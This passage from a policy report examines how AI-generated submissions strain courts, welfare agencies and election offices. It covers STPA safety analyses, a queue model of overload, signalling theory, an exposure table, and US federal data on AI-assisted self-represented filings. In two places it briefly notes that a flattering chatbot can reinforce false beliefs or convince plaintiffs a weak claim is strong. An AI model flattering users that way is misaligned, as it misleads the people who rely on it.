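An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the components. An analyst would list the website, the text-alert service and the telephone line, ask how each could fail, and estimate each failure's effects and probability. This would show that the office needs a backup if the text contractor's system goes down. It would be less likely to reveal that the deputy has no authority to send an alert, because no component has failed. Probabilities of failure also make more sense for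 a corroding tank than for a forger who chooses when to act. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with FMEA-type and other traditional methods, STPA found every accident scenario the others found and many more, at lower cost. However, they developed STPA themselves, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

### Applications to Dutch welfare

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin dispenser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They concluded that STPA's four steps work for AI with some adaptation, for example to deal with opaque models. They pointed out that engineers developed STPA for technologies where people agree on which outcomes are unsafe, such as an aircraft crash, whereas people dispute which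 effects of AI count as harm. That difficulty is greater in public welfare, where the same office has to pay benefits and enforce the rules for receiving them.

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) examined two Dutch social security agencies, the Unemployment Insurance Agency and the Social Insurance Bank. They began with an actor analysis, which maps the organisations involved in a problem and their aims and powers. They based it on documents and on interviews with experts, which they held during the analysis and also used to check its results. They found that the agencies were under pressure to be both efficient and humane, to serve citizens while pursuing fraud, and to fit decisions to individuals while treating everyone equally. A new national supervisor for algorithms had no formal powers at the time.

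Segeren and colleagues used this material to list six losses. A citizen might claim benefits wrongly, fail to claim benefits they are entitled to, have their benefits wrongly assessed, face an unjust or disproportionate investigation, get inefficient help, or be unable to exercise their rights. The three hazards were flawed logic in an algorithm, flawed information in an algorithm, and citizens misunderstanding the role of algorithms. The researchers then drew control structures for each agency and for the wider network of organisations, and developed a loss scenario from each hazard.

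In the scenario about flawed information, an auditor who examined only one agency could easily miss the problem. Dutch welfare bodies exchange data automatically through a network called SUWInet. They may define the same term differently or receive data late, and a change in one organisation's records can affect a decision in another. Segeren and colleagues suggest using common definitions and mapping which systems depend on which.

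The wide scope also made it difficult for Segeren and colleagues to formulate specific safety constraints. They left these out, so their analysis does not include requirements like those for the polling place. Their hazards are also rather general, and one of them, "flawed logic" in an algorithm, is close to a cause within one component. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to list such causes as hazards. The study plausibly explains how harm could arise, but the researchers did not test whether any of their suggested remedies would reduce it.

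*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) had a narrower subject and involved more kinds of people in the analysis. The researchers worked with a Dutch municipality that publishes a register of the algorithms it uses. They studied Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. Avola follows rules encoded by people rather than patterns learned from data, so the study concerns automated advice in general more than recent AI.

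The eight participants were four municipal staff, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two advisers from civil society organisations. The research team interviewed the municipal staff, drafted a map of the system from the register and other documents, and held a workshop with the outside participants. Six of the eight then attended three-hour mapping workshops, where each marked up a large printed copy of the map. The research team combined the six maps and carried out the rest of the STPA itself.

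The municipal staff added the political bodies that approve and supervise the system. The civil society advisers added complaint channels missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. De Troya and colleagues used the combined map to identify three losses: a citizen wrongly denied benefits, a gradual decline in the system's performance, and a citizen unable to contest a decision. Their four loss scenarios follow a mistake from the caseworker to the complaints procedure, the ombudsman and finally the courts.

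In these scenarios, Avola uses out-of-date information and recommends refusing an application. The caseworker trusts the program because it "implements the law", and approves the refusal. The citizen complains, and the municipality sends the complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case. Nobody looks for patterns across complaints, so the developer never learns of the error. The ombudsman asks how the municipality tested Avola and receives a document that mentions "legal tests" without describing them.

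Each person in this chain could follow the normal procedure. But the scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers did not measure how often Avola was wrong. The municipality had no figure either. Its assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in that assessment. Their firmest finding is that the municipality lacked the feedback needed to detect a systematic fault, and that this was not apparent from the public register.

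The ombudsman's researchers had doubts about the exercise itself. One noted that the link between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map, and the other said their own work started from human interests rather than systems. Participation in the analysis was also limited. Because STPA is complicated, de Troya and colleagues asked participants to help only with the map. No welfare claimants took part, and the team drew up the final list of losses itself, although people's values differ most at that step.

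### Testing with simulated populations

A map can show that an agency might become overloaded, but not how many submissions would overload it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore propose stress-testing institutions with simulated populations. Each simulated person would be a language model agent that plays a role and can send comments or respond to others. Researchers could connect thousands of these agents to a simulated agency with limited staff, then change the volume of submissions or the agency's rules.

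The draft suggests several things to measure. Researchers could find how many comments it takes before the useful ones become too hard to pick out, or compare the variety of opinions before and after most of the simulated public starts using the same model. They could also measure how much harder a false belief becomes to correct the longer a flattering chatbot reinforces it. In the polling-place case, a simulation could compare how many voters go to the fairgrounds when the correction arrives after 30 minutes and after three hours.

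Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents reproduced human behaviour in social experiments, and another study that simulated a legislature. They acknowledge that the agents inherit biases from their models and recommend checking results against real data. These biases are a particular problem for research on variety of opinion, because if models produce a narrower range of ideas than people do, a simulated public may be too uniform from the start. Agents that imitate ordinary survey answers well may also poorly predict how a tired voter behaves on seeing two contradictory messages, and there may be little real data for checking simulations of rare events.

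Simulation is more credible for questions that depend less on psychology. If a clerk needs ten minutes per complaint, a model of the office can show when waits will exceed a legal deadline, regardless of why people filed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also want to use simulations to validate the thresholds in their proposed Institutional Safety Levels, which would tie uses of AI in public bodies to mandatory safeguards. Officials could use a simulation to find a threshold worth investigating, but given the doubts about realism, they would need evidence from actual use before relying on it.

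### Learning from incidents and near misses

Some of that evidence can come from incident reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused a loss but did not. If a voter rings at 6.20 p.m. and the office corrects the false notice before anyone acts on it, turnout figures will show nothing unusual. The office will learn only from a report that its hotline worked, or that the deputy spent ten minutes looking for a password. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that organisations share incidents and near misses. Doing so could help a neighbouring county, which may face the same forgery the next day.

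Reports are useful only if someone can act on them. In Avola's case, citizens could complain, but their complaints apparently did not yield information about the program. Segeren and colleagues warn that managers who watch a few performance targets too strictly will miss other signs of trouble. One of the agencies they studied has a management group that discusses its algorithms, and the other holds workshops where employees from different divisions can raise problems they have noticed.

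Staff also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. In interviews at engineering companies, Leveson and Thomas commonly hear that managers ignore feedback and that employees fear punishment for failure. Election officials have another reason to stay silent, because publicising a near miss could damage the public confidence they are trying to protect. Election offices could share the details quickly among themselves and publish an account after the result is final, though a long delay would give voters reason to be suspicious.

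Another weakness of incident reports is that they cover only what has already happened. Leveson and Thomas therefore recommend leading indicators, warning signs that an assumption behind the safety design no longer holds. The election office's plan assumes that the deputy can log in, that the contractor can deliver 3,000 messages in a few minutes, and that operators recognise a suspicious call. The office can test all of these assumptions in a drill a month before the election. The drill may show that the contractor has changed its software, even if no forger has ever targeted the county.

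### How far to trust the analysis

Leveson and Thomas describe their categories of unsafe control action as provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst can still miss hazards within them. Someone who leaves the text-alert contractor off the map, for example, will never ask what happens when its messages arrive late. Leveson and Thomas include such overlooked hazards among the causes of accidents. AI makes these omissions more likely, because a new capability can create a scenario that nobody had reason to consider a year earlier. An institution therefore has to repeat the analysis as technology and working practices change.

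An institution's priorities may also change. Segeren and colleagues describe how Dutch politics emphasised efficiency and fraud control in the early 2010s, moved towards care for citizens after the childcare benefits scandal, and has recently returned to efficiency. Analysts in 2012 and 2022 could have listed the same losses but ranked them in opposite orders. STPA makes such a ranking visible, but it provides no way to decide which ranking is right.

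Neither Dutch welfare study was designed to test whether these analyses prevent institutional failures. Both only identify possible causes and remedies. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has an independent technical authority, which can make safety decisions without deferring to project managers. Leveson and Thomas say this authority has been extremely effective, for more than 50 years, in eliminating the accidents the programme covers. This record supports a kind of control that an STPA might recommend, but it isn't evidence for STPA itself, which was developed much later. Submarine accidents are also easier to recognise and count than wrongly refused benefits.

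Serious election failures are rare, so comparing counties that have done a safety analysis with counties that haven't could take many years. An office could learn something sooner by running the false-notice drill before and after it adopts the new requirements. Each time, it would measure how long the correction takes and how many voters in a test group receive and believe it.

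## What makes one institutional function more exposed than another?

A court or an election office cannot run a full safety analysis on everything it does, so it needs a way to decide where to start. It can look for the functions most exposed to AI, meaning those it would perform much better or worse if AI's capabilities or cost changed. Exposure can vary widely within one office. Cheap, fluent AI-generated text can drown out an election office's announcements to voters while hardly affecting its ballot count.

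A function is more exposed to the extent that:

- submitting something costs far less than checking it
- officials have a duty to process, meaning a legal obligation to receive and deal with what people submit, whatever the volume
- officials treat effort or fluent writing as a sign of sincerity or merit
- capacity is hard to add
- deadlines are short
- errors are hard to reverse

AI most directly affects the gap between the effort needed to submit something and the effort needed to check it. Drafting becomes easier, as in the earlier debt-collection example, but the court and the other side still have to deal with each filing. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a lawyer who defends employers estimates that a case against a self-represented plaintiff can cost 10% to 15% more than a typical employment claim, partly because these plaintiffs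 file so many motions.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports a search of 12 countries that found 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service. In 87% of them, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, and in almost all cases they handled the rest of the process themselves. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The paper describes the strain on services so far as moderate, and its method cannot show that AI caused it. The search included only surges that somebody had already attributed to AI, and the paper has yearly volume figures for only 25 of them. Officials also recognise machine-written prose more easily than machine-completed forms, so the collection probably over-represents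 services that accept free text.

Officials who have a duty to process submissions cannot refuse the work this cost gap creates. Such a duty can cause trouble even without AI. After the 2020 US election, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, activists sent local election offices so many public-records requests that Maricopa County had to divert substantial staff time from running elections to retrieving documents. Some duties have limits. British public bodies can refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer, though Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that nobody designed these rules for machine-generated requests.

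Fixed capacity, short deadlines and irreversible errors make a function fragile under any kind of stress, such as a flu outbreak among clerks. They make it more exposed to AI when AI changes how much material officials receive or how far they can trust it.

### How a small rise in load can cause a long delay

A simple queue shows why spare capacity matters so much. Suppose one clerk handles cases one at a time, in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, averaging λ a month, and the clerk can complete μ a month on average. Handling times vary at random, and a case already under way needs as much further work, on average, as a new one.

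A new case finds an average of L cases already in the office, including the one on the clerk's desk. It has to wait for all of them and then for its own handling, each of which takes 1/μ of a month on average. Its mean time in the office is therefore W = (L + 1)/μ. The number of cases in the office also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each case spends there, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

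W = 1/(μ − λ)

The mean time a case spends in the office, in months, is 1 divided by the difference between monthly capacity and monthly arrivals. With capacity for 100 cases and 80 arrivals, the mean is 1/20 of a month, or about a day and a half. If arrivals rise by a fifth, to 96, the mean time rises fivefold, to a quarter of a month. At 99 arrivals it is a whole month, and at 100 or more the backlog keeps growing, so the mean time never settles.

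Longer submissions can do as much harm as extra ones. If the original 80 cases each take a fifth longer to handle, capacity falls to about 83 a month and the mean time rises to 0.3 months, six times the original figure. This matters because Schmitz and colleagues found greater complexity in 90% of their cases and greater numbers in only 60%. More staff would help with both problems, while a limit on how many requests each person can make would not help with complexity. If the office with 96 arrivals could raise its capacity from 100 to 120, its cases would move slightly faster than they did before the surge. But an office may need a year to hire and train a clerk, and a court may need legislation to get another judge.

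Real courts and agencies break most of the model's assumptions. A court has several judges, who may specialise, and it usually takes urgent cases first. Cases often arrive in bunches, and parties settle or give up while they wait. The parties spend much of a lawsuit gathering evidence and negotiating, so a fivefold increase in the clerk's delay might add only a few days to a year-long case. Agencies often read comments in a batch after the deadline, and can answer a hundred people who raise the same point with one paragraph. In a vote count, the main danger is missing the legal deadline for certifying the result.

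The formula's exact multiples are therefore a poor guide to any particular court. But a modest increase in workload can still cause serious delays at an office close to its limit, while an office with slack may be barely affected.

The evidence on delay is mixed. *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for the courts*, in The Decoder, reports that lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, but according to Futurism the average case has not become measurably longer. In Australia, the president of the Fair Work Commission, an employment tribunal, has said that its growing caseload is slowing cases down. Tomlinson and Meers, who quote the remark in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, caution that nobody yet knows how far AI is responsible. Delay is also an incomplete measure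 of strain, because an overloaded official can keep to the timetable by reading less carefully.

### What the cost of taking part filters out

Until recently, the effort of writing kept many of these queues short. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in the lecture that Tomlinson and Meers discuss that the availability and cost of lawyers used to limit the number of claims. In the standard economic model, people submit something when they expect to gain more than it costs them. High costs therefore reduce numbers by removing claims worth little money, some of which may be good claims. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) argues that most barriers to justice come down to cost, and reports that lawyers in the United States charge an average of $292 an hour. At that rate, a tenant with an indisputable claim to a $250 deposit would lose money after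 one hour of advice, while a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million could afford many hours.

Effort spent on writing, like the expense of suing, can act as a signal, especially to a reader who cannot judge the content. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, considered judges who must review technical regulations without much scientific training. Such a judge may be unable to tell whether an agency's analysis of lead exposure is right, but can see that it is long, detailed and polished. Producing it took money and staff that the agency could have used elsewhere, which suggests that the agency expects large benefits from the rule. If the agency and the judge tend to value the same things, the judge has some reason to uphold the rule. Stephenson compares this to expensive advertising, which can show that a firm is confident its customers will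 come back.

On this theory, the written reasons don't have to be the agency's real reasons, as long as they took substantial resources to produce. A language model that drafted the same document overnight would remove the signal, even if every sentence were correct.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues extend the idea from agencies to citizens. They describe a public-comment system with identity checks so strong that one person can hardly pose as many, so each comment comes from a different real person who is entitled to send it. Officials can still misread the comments if most people use AI to write them, because officials have learned to treat coherent arguments, good style and large numbers as rough signs of how much people know and care. Suppose 3,000 residents each send two well-argued pages against closing a bus route. Ten years ago, officials could have inferred that thousands of people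 had given up an evening to write. Now some letters may have taken an evening and others thirty seconds, and they look alike. Officials will overestimate the opposition if they assume every letter took an evening, or dismiss people who care a great deal if they assume each took thirty seconds.

Some of the best evidence that this kind of signal weakens comes from hiring. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using the models placed more value on excellent letters written by people. The study concluded that the models had made letters less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined a similar loss of information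 on the job site Freelancer.com. Galdin explained in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there may receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so they rely on the written application to judge applicants' ability. Overloaded officials are in a similar position. A flood of fluent text is likely to make shortcuts like this unreliable just when officials most need them.

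The comparison with hiring has limits. A recruiter can choose among applicants on a general impression, but a judge has to apply the law to each claim. Losing effort as a signal matters less when officials read submissions for content and can check what they say. Effort was also a flawed signal before AI, because a large firm could send a polished submission about something it barely cared about, while a parent with two jobs might have cared deeply and sent nothing.

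If officials can no longer learn from other people's effort, they have to find out more for themselves. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, warns that officials' incentives to gather information may not match the public's interest. Making the process harder again would not necessarily help. Stephenson's *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* concludes that making a rule harder to enact makes an agency more expert if it would otherwise have regulated without investigating, because it now wants to be sure the rule is worth the trouble. The article also finds that the same change makes an agency less expert if it would otherwise have done nothing, because it has less reason to study a problem it is unlikely to act on. These results concern agencies rather than citizens, but they count against assuming that friction always produces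 better information.

### Why everyone submits more

When writing takes less effort, participants' incentives also change. Suppose ten groups each send an agency ten comments, and the staff have 200 hours to read them. Each comment gets two hours, and each group gets a tenth of the staff's time. One group then uses AI to send twenty comments, which raises its share to 18% and lowers each other group's share to 9%. If the other groups respond by sending twenty as well, each group is back to a tenth, but each comment gets only one hour, and the staff have to read twice as much text that makes much the same points.

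Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as a congestion game, which the game theorist Robert Rosenthal analysed in 1973. In such a game, what each player gets from a shared resource depends on how many others use it, as with drivers on a road. Here the resource is officials' attention. No group can improve its position by going back to ten comments alone, although all of them would be better off if they all did. When ten more comments took a week to write, the effort discouraged groups from starting.

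The argument assumes that groups get more attention by sending more comments. If officials considered each distinct point only once, repeating it would gain a group nothing, although groups that believed otherwise might still do so. The argument also applies poorly to individual entitlements. If a thousand tenants use AI to claim deposits that their landlords have wrongly kept, they will slow one another down, but most will still be better off than if they had never claimed.

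### A provisional comparison of ten functions

The following table rates ten functions against the six criteria. The ratings are provisional judgements, not measurements. A function's exposure is high if checking a submission clearly takes more work than making one, and medium if this gap is only partial. Both ratings also require at least two other criteria to be clearly met. All other functions are rated low. The gap in work counts most because AI changes it most directly.

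| Function | Checking costs more than submitting | Duty to process | Effort read as a signal | Capacity hard to add | Short deadlines | Errors hard to reverse | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing intake | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | High |
| Fact-finding in court | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | High |
| Sentencing | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Medium |
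| Voter information | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | High |
| Challenges to voter registrations | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | High |
| Vote counting | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Low |
| Public comment on rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | High |
| Public-records requests | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | High |
| Benefit decisions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Medium |
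| Safety inspection | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Low |

Vote counting has a low exposure rating because each voter may cast only one ballot, and better writing does not give a ballot more weight. The rating covers the effect of easily produced text and images, not attacks on the computers that count the votes. Inspectors usually choose which sites to visit and can look at the machinery themselves. They would be more exposed if they began to rely on paperwork from firms.

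Sentencing is harder to classify. Outsiders cannot overload a judge with sentences to pass, although a letter of remorse is weaker evidence if a model could have written it. The rating would rise to high if the court started using a model to recommend sentences, because the model could produce in seconds a recommendation that the judge might need an hour to check against the file.

Schmitz and colleagues would probably be more worried about benefit decisions. Their risk matrix has 13 factors, which include how much an applicant stands to gain as well as the effort of submitting, the duty to process and spare capacity. They expect the greatest near-term risk in services that pay well but that people have tended to avoid because applying was difficult, such as court claims and tax returns. Budgets can make this worse, since governments often assume that many eligible people will never apply.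 In Brazil, some people have tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and where officials accept such documents, checking them clearly takes more work than submitting them.

Disrupting a highly exposed function may do only limited harm. A surge in records requests could badly disrupt the office that answers them, but most people who get a late reply can still use it. A voter who believes a false notice about a polling place, however, may lose the chance to vote. An election office with time to analyse only one of these functions should therefore choose voter information.

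Local rules, a new form or a larger budget could change many of the ratings. A proper test would rate the functions of one country's institutions in advance and then check which came under strain. Schmitz and colleagues call for a similar test of their own factors, which they drew mostly from theory and earlier surges in demand.

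## What has AI-assisted filing done to the courts?

Court filing intake is one of the functions most exposed to AI, and US federal court records are good enough to show how it has changed. Since 2023, far more people have brought federal civil cases without a lawyer. These pro se litigants have generated much more paperwork, but their cases do not yet take measurably longer. Researchers still disagree about how much of the increase AI caused.

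### More plaintiffs without lawyers

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, leaving out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They combined annual counts from the courts' administrative office with a database that follows individual cases. The self-represented share starts at a different level in each source, but it rose by almost six percentage points in both.

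| Fiscal year (to September) | Self-represented cases | Share in annual counts | Share in case database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before AI | 23,210 | About 11% | About 14% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly constant, so there is no sign that people dropped their lawyers in large numbers. Almost all the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. An average of 19,705 cases a year had a self-represented plaintiff between 2015 and 2022, compared with 39,167 in 2025. Cases with a self-represented defendant became slightly less common. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in their busiest year before AI.

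Vermont shows most clearly how AI could produce such an increase. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but received 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the additional cases came from immigrants asking a judge to order the federal immigration agency to decide their delayed applications. Online groups recommended Vermont because its court was small and fast, and they shared instructions for using AI. One Reddit user who wrote a guide had Microsoft Copilot draft the petition and then paid a lawyer $150 to check it. These applicants had real grievances. Their cases hardly affected the national figures, since the 2024 share in the case database would have been 16.6% without Vermont instead of 17.1%.

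Filing counts alone cannot show whether plaintiffs elsewhere used AI. Shah and Levy therefore ran Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The flagged share then rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% the following year, and from 10.5% in 2025 to 18.0% in the first part of 2026. These results are good evidence that AI drafting has spread through the federal courts, but they don't measure how many self-represented plaintiffs use AI, because the sample includes lawyers' complaints and comes from an archive with relatively few self-represented ones.

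### Busier cases, but not slower ones

A docket is a court's official log of a case, with an entry for each motion, response, order or hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to cases in the 54 of 94 federal districts that had complete records. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI.

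This figure reflects growth in both the number of self-represented cases and the number of entries in each. Entries per self-represented case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of such cases grew by about 87%. Cases with lawyers also had 23% more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. The court's workload may have risen less than the entry count, since a scheduling notice takes far less time than a contested motion.

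Delay is harder to measure because many recent cases have not finished. Suppose half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen. A researcher who looks at cases filed a year ago will find that only the quick ones have ended, and may conclude that the court has become twice as fast. Shah and Levy avoid this error by choosing a window of W days, usually 180, and keeping only cases filed at least W days before their data end. For any number of days t up to W, they calculate:

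Share closed by day t = (retained cases that closed within t days) ÷ (all retained cases)

Cases filed in each month then have the same amount of time to finish. But a short window gives no information about slow cases, and a long one excludes the newest filings, which are the most likely to involve AI.

On this measure, self-represented cases filed in fiscal 2023 to 2025 closed about as quickly as those filed before the pandemic. Windows of 90 and 365 days gave similar results. Shah told the Washington Post that courts unable to manage the surge "will basically have to grind to a halt", according to Futurism. This is a forecast, but the queue model shows why delays could appear suddenly once a court runs out of spare capacity. Steady closing times also do not rule out that judges are reading filings less carefully.

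### Do complaints drafted with AI fare worse?

Outcomes have changed little overall. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked separately at complaints that appear to be written with AI. The study starts from about 2.8 million federal filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of those filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% of those filed afterwards. These figures come from the same case database that Shah and Levy used, so they don't independently confirm the increase. Cohen-Sasson's *Artificial Access to Justice* (2026), on the research site SSRN, is another version of the same paper, with the same figures and almost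 the same abstract.

Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs on three features associated with AI text: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. The complaints came from civil rights cases and the broad category of "other statutory" cases, where self-representation had grown most. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier share of high-scoring complaints from the later share. The difference was 13.9% of complaints written without a court's standard form.

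Among finished cases of this kind, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may add citations without the specific facts that federal judges require. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and a flattering chatbot may persuade plaintiffs that a poor claim is strong. The win rate for flagged complaints was no higher either (6.4% against 8.4%), but that comparison is very weak because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment, and plaintiffs won three of them.

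The gap in dismissals may partly reflect timing. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending but does not apply a correction like Shah and Levy's. Because flagged complaints became more common over time, they are newer on average than the others. Quick dismissals are overrepresented among new cases that have already finished, which would make flagged complaints look worse than they are.

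Even if the gap is real, it would be consistent with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy found. About a sixth of the finished cases had flagged complaints, so a 7.5-point difference in those cases would raise the overall dismissal rate by only slightly more than one point.

### How much of the increase did AI cause?

Shah and Levy argue that such a sharp rise in the number of cases, after two decades of stability, is difficult to explain unless AI played a part. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so researchers have no similar group without access and can only compare recent years with earlier ones.

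Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that those decades were not so stable. It says Shah and Levy's own data show self-represented filings rising by 42% between 2008 and 2012, from 10% of the total to 14%. The size of that rise is uncertain, because Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives an increase of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, based on figures from the courts' administrative office. But if the share did rise by four points around the Great Recession, an increase about two-thirds the size of the recent one happened without chatbots.

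The critic offers household debt as one alternative explanation, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Debt would mainly add self-represented defendants, but their numbers fell. Hardship can also lead people to sue, as when homeowners try to stop a foreclosure. However, Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The newcomers therefore do not seem to be poorer than earlier filers.

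Federal policy is another possible cause. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation. The critic argues that people then had to sue for themselves. This may have contributed to the 2025 figures, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% by September 2024, before the administration changed.

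Immigration enforcement could also matter, because Shah and Levy's case types include petitions from detained immigrants. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that Colorado's chief federal magistrate judge expected civil filings to double in 2026 because of both immigration petitions and AI-assisted suits.

Shah and Levy also point out that the increase was greatest in "simple" case types, such as civil rights and foreclosure, where drafting is a large part of the work, and much smaller in "complex" ones, such as patents. The critic answers that people with little money are more likely to be in a foreclosure case than a patent case, so financial hardship would produce the same pattern.

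The docket figures weaken this evidence further. In complex case types, entries per court rose by 82% while entries per case hardly changed, which implies about 80% more self-represented cases. The same calculation gives about 88% for simple types. The Vermont petitions may account for some of the growth in complex cases, but the contrast between complex and simple types is smaller than it first appears.

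The critic's doubts about AI detectors are less persuasive. Detectors can wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal documents. But their own test wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, which would make the true share of complaints with AI text higher than the measured one. The critic also mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings.

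Despite these objections, the evidence still shows that self-represented cases have risen and AI drafting has spread. AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise. Filings accelerated as chatbot use grew, they mostly involved people who chose to sue, and in Vermont they followed instructions that named the AI tools. But nobody has a credible estimate of how many of the new cases people would have filed without AI.

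### State courts, Australia and Britain

State and local courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation in the United States, and AI use may be much higher there than in federal courts. A Stanford study estimated that in Santa Clara County, California, people used AI for 72% of self-represented complaints and 34% of lawyers' complaints in 2026, according to Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*. Detectors gave widely different results. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* explains that the specialised vocabulary and standard passages in legal documents confuse detectors trained on general language. The Stanford figures measure how people write complaints, and are weak evidence of whether AI led them to sue.

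Australia's Fair Work Commission has reported a rise in cases similar to the one in the US federal courts. Tomlinson and Meers quote its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, as saying that it received a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023, around 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. Hatcher considers AI the only reasonable explanation for most of this growth. Tomlinson and Meers are more cautious, because changes in the law and other local factors can also affect the number of claims. For Britain, they cite Sir Geoffrey Vos's forecast that AI will lead to many more civil claims, but they give no comparable figures.

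The most recent American figures show self-represented filings still rising. According to Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, these filings were more than 80% higher in New Jersey's federal court in the first eleven months of 2026 than in 2024. In the District of Columbia, they have doubled since 2019 and make up almost a third of civil cases.

### Who gains and who pays

AI gives some people a legal remedy they would otherwise not have. In *GenAI revolutionizing court filings*, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gives the example of a homeowner in Arkansas who has paid a contractor $25,000 for bathroom work that he never did. Hiring a lawyer may cost too much for a claim of that size, but a chatbot gives her a decent petition that she can file after minor changes.

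Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities over his son's rejected applications. None took the case. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and one partly survived a motion to dismiss.

More people can also get something from the courts even when success rates are stable. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days of filing rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Some of the additional settlements presumably went to people who would otherwise have received nothing, though Shah and Levy do not report what the settlements were worth. Cohen-Sasson adds that a hearing can matter to people even if they lose.

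AI-assisted filing burdens court staff, defendants and, if queues lengthen, other litigants. Lawyers told Futurism that large numbers of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands.

Judges have had different experiences. A Washington state judge told Law360 that litigants who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in twenty minutes. James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal court in the District of Columbia, had not noticed a significant increase on his docket. He found filings by self-represented litigants somewhat more coherent, though sometimes longer and more convoluted, and had seen invented citations only in lawyers' briefs.

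So far, the evidence supports keeping access open. The federal data show more people reaching court and no general increase in delay, at least for cases that close within a year. The case for open access could weaken in a court near capacity, and the Fair Work Commission says its cases already take longer.

### How courts have responded

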